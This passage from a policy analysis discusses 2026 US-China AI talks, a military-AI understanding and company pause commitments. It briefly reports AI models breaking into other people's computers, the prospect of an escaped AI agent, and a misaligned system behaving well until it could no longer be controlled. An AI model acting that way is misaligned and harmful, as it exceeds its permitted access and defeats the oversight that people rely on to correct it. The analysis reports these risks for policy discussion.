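In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November, while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" and promised it in November.

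According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said around 10 November that the work had begun. He expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He described the incident channel as still being set up.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions. According to VOA, the agreement did not appear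 in any written statement after the talks.

No separate session of the dialogue is publicly known to have happened by early December. The summit may have been the promised exchange, officials may have met privately, or the meeting may be late. The only known result is an unwritten understanding between the two presidents about military AI. It resembles one of the conditions over which the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic nine months earlier, but it leaves each military free to decide what counts as human involvement.

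American and Chinese officials had met earlier, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss AI risks, but they did not hold a second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put the agreement in writing. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action but is less formal.

Neither government has given anything up through the dialogue so far. Both can continue every training run they had planned, and Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Trump has also said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The incident channel might still keep one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, and it would be useful in any later negotiations about limits.

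### Why companies paused and Washington did not

Companies have made larger sacrifices than governments to reduce AI risk since 2025, but they can cancel most of their commitments themselves. Laws are harder to repeal, though most require less.

| Commitment | Cost accepted so far | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | None | Anthropic, which did |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of frontier training | OpenAI, which did after repairs |
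| Anthropic's limits on military use | A $200 million contract and work for defense contractors | Anthropic |
| Biden's reporting order | Paperwork for companies | The president, who did |
| White House accord | Audits and controls at the companies | Each company, for itself |
| California's SB 53 | Published policies and small fines | The state legislature or Congress |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Risk assessments, with large fines possible | The European Parliament and member governments |
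| US-China dialogue | None | Either government |

The companies may have paused more out of fear of lawsuits and bad publicity than out of concern about existential risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acted after their models had broken into other people's computers, which can lead to claims for damages and makes customers nervous. But test results led OpenAI to slow work on Astra, which had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions still came within three months of the attack, when regulators and journalists were watching closely, so it is hard to tell how OpenAI would have treated the same results under less scrutiny.

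A company's motive for pausing matters less if it pauses reliably. If it pauses because it fears being sued, stronger liability rules might make it pause sooner. But this incentive depends on visible incidents. If a misaligned system behaved well until people could no longer control it, its developer would have no embarrassing break-in to respond to before then.

The US federal government's inaction may reflect the Trump administration more than governments in general. Biden required reports on safety tests, California and New York have passed laws, and the EU can take a dangerous model off its market. A president who agreed with Representative Ansari would act very differently from Trump.

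That explanation is only partly convincing. Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety under Biden either. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed a stricter bill than SB 53, partly because he thought it might hold back innovation. Competition from China would also pressure any American president. And if the explanation is right, it is a reason to doubt promises that the next president can cancel, since a superintelligence project might last through several elections.

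The comparison also leaves out how a government would respond to an alarming test result in its own frontier laboratory, the case that matters most to supporters of a state project. Governments have been regulators and customers in these events, and none is known to have faced such a result. OpenAI announced its pauses and let METR and Redwood Research report what they had found. A military laboratory could keep secret both the test result and the decision to continue.
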